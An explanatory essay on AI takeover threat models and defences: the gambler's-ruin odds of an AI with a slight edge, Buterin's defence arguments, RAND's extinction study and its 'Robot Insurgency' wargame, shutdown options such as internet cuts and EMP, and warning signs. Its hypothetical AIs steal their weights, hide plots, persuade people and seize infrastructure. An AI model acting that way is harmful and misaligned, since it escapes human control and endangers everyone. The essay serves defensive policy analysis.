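*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an AI could defeat people just by consistently making slightly better decisions, without new physics or rapid self-improvement. Its example is the video game Dota 2, where player ratings run from 0 to about 14,000. If every 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning, a player rated 14,000 has odds of about 6,561 to 1 (3⁸) in a game where everyone else is rated 2,000.

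That is a huge gap in skill, so the example doesn't really show what a slight one would do. A standard problem in probability, called the gambler's ruin, is a better guide. Suppose humans have 100 units of power and the AI has 10. They fight a series of small contests, each of which transfers one unit from the loser to the winner, until one side has nothing. If the AI wins each contest with chance p, and r is (1 − p)/p, its chance of taking everything is:

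(1 − rⁱ) / (1 − rᴺ)

Here i is the number of units the AI starts with and N is the total. Even if p is only 0.52 and the AI starts with a tenth as much as its opponents, it wins about 55 per cent of the time. If it starts with one unit, its chance is only about 8 per cent, because it will probably lose everything before its advantage can add up.

So the essay is right that a slight edge can be decisive. But the struggle with 10 units lasts an average of about 1,265 contests, and people would almost certainly notice it. They might learn from the early contests, or stop competing and cut the power. The calculation also suggests that people should concentrate on the period when an AI has very little. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that make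 up a trained AI. An AI that can't steal its own weights will find it harder to get its first unit.

### What if defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks takeover stories underestimate defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he complains that the leading AI in that scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely change. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and virus detectors in our buildings.

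Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, and quick tests that lead infected people to stay at home might cut it threefold. A modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5, or 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. With these measures, that would fall to 15/18, or less than one, so the outbreak would die out. The estimate assumes that people install the equipment nearly everywhere. An AI designing a disease would also know about these defences and could try to get around them.

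He claims that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack at all if there was a high chance that the attack would partly fail. He doesn't expect people to come through such an attack unharmed. His claim is plausible, but this deterrence would last only as long as the AI couldn't expect better odds later.

Buterin is more optimistic than most security experts about defending against hacking. He thinks software developers will eventually use AI to find bugs before they release their software, leaving attackers little to find. He concedes that an attacker who got such a tool first would find many flaws. A lot of essential equipment also runs on old software that nobody updates, so the dangerous period could be long. He suggests that people guard against persuasion by using their own AIs to check what they read. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser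 that was only slightly less intelligent.

Buterin says humans could put up a fight only if the hostile AI doesn't already control the police and other local defences, can't hack every country's defences at once, and doesn't have such a hold on the news that nobody wants to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the defenders' AIs have to be loyal, and they think people won't know how to make them loyal. They expect the AIs to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent such cooperation. He also suggests using simple, fast models to search a more capable AI's memory and messages for signs of a plot.

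The objection about loyalty is serious for any defence that depends on a very capable AI, but it matters less for simpler ones, such as air filters or manual valves at a waterworks, which can't change sides. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence during a takeover attempt would also work against a company or government that used an obedient AI to seize power.

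### Could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

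A RAND report examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, because there are too many people in too many places. It couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would cut themselves off. Extreme heating could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying it is unclear how AI would help bring this about.

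The study concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction, since none of these outcomes could happen by accident;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people, because it would still have to find the survivors after society collapsed.

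At present, an AI that killed most people would soon lose its own power supply.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to three methods people have thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could then take as long as it liked to kill people.

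The Rotterdam figure, about one death for every 8,000 people, makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country. A rogue AI with no soldiers or robots might frighten people badly without being able to make them obey.

But the Observatory is right that killing everyone is much harder than taking control. The difference matters most for RAND's last requirement. Dutch officials and workers kept the country running during the occupation. If survivors did the same for an AI, it could win without being able to look after itself, though its need for human workers might keep it from killing everyone.

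### What would a government do in the first week?

RAND has also studied how a government might respond to an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four two-hour runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants have to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.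 They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

The participants found they could do little until they identified the attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Wrongly blaming China might have started a war between two countries that were both victims.

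Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the robots would have come from foreign companies. In one session, participants realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to coordinate a response. They also disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might smash equipment that the country needed.

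We can't use the exercise to predict who would win, because RAND scripted the AI's successes and nobody played the AI or tried to outwit it. It is better evidence of what officials would lack. Identifying the attacker could also take longer than the week the script allowed. Even with the records, OpenAI took a week after the attack stopped to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

### How much would it cost to switch the AI off?

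In all four runs, participants wanted to counterattack once they knew they were facing an AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examined three options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and anywhere in the world. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* that people suggest such things without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

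One option is to send another AI to hunt the rogue one, but people might also lose control of an AI capable enough to win. Another is to shut down much of the internet. This would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt payments, hospitals and deliveries, and copies inside a data centre could keep running. The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating a pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. This would knock out much of the power supply as well as the AI, and another nuclear state might think it was under attack. Vermeer found significant limitations and risks in all three options.

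In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases require people to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI could attack.

Preparation also matters when shutting everything down would harm people, because it affects whether an AI would believe a threat to do so. The AI might reasonably expect people to back down if a month without the internet would cause famine. Tested backups at hospitals, banks and food suppliers would let people bear the shutdown for longer and give the AI more reason to take the threat seriously.

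### Would people act on warning signs?

Karnofsky expects an AI uprising to give some warning but doubts the warning would be enough to stop it, because the uprising could break out as suddenly as a revolution. A commenter replied that people could also start fighting quickly, and that an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, giving them a reason to unite instead of dividing as they do in a civil war. But the commenter didn't think this was a strong objection, since countries have often failed to cooperate on problems that affect them all.

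The commenter also asked whether AIs with slightly different goals might fight each other and give people time to react. Karnofsky thought there was no clear answer, since developers might train the AIs in similar ways.

People would unite only if they agreed that a takeover was under way, and warning signs are usually ambiguous. Suppose 2 per cent of advanced AIs are planning a takeover, and alarming behaviour appears in 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. When people see such behaviour, the chance that the AI is planning a takeover is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 per cent, which means about five false alarms for every real one.

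Even if there were only a 16 per cent chance that the alarm was real, shutting the AI down would make sense if a takeover would be a hundred times as bad as a needless shutdown. But the company that shuts it down bears most of the losses, while everyone shares the benefit. Its rivals may carry on and take its customers. After three or four false alarms, managers might also ignore the next one.

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerate how much people would miss. In their book, hundreds of companies use the AI Sable with no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Kraus expects that job losses, scams and other disruptions would have made people much warier by then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim.

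Rivals can work together against something that kills their people, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War when both contributed to the campaign that eradicated smallpox. But nobody disputed that smallpox was killing people, whereas governments might have to act against an AI on evidence that some of their own experts disputed.
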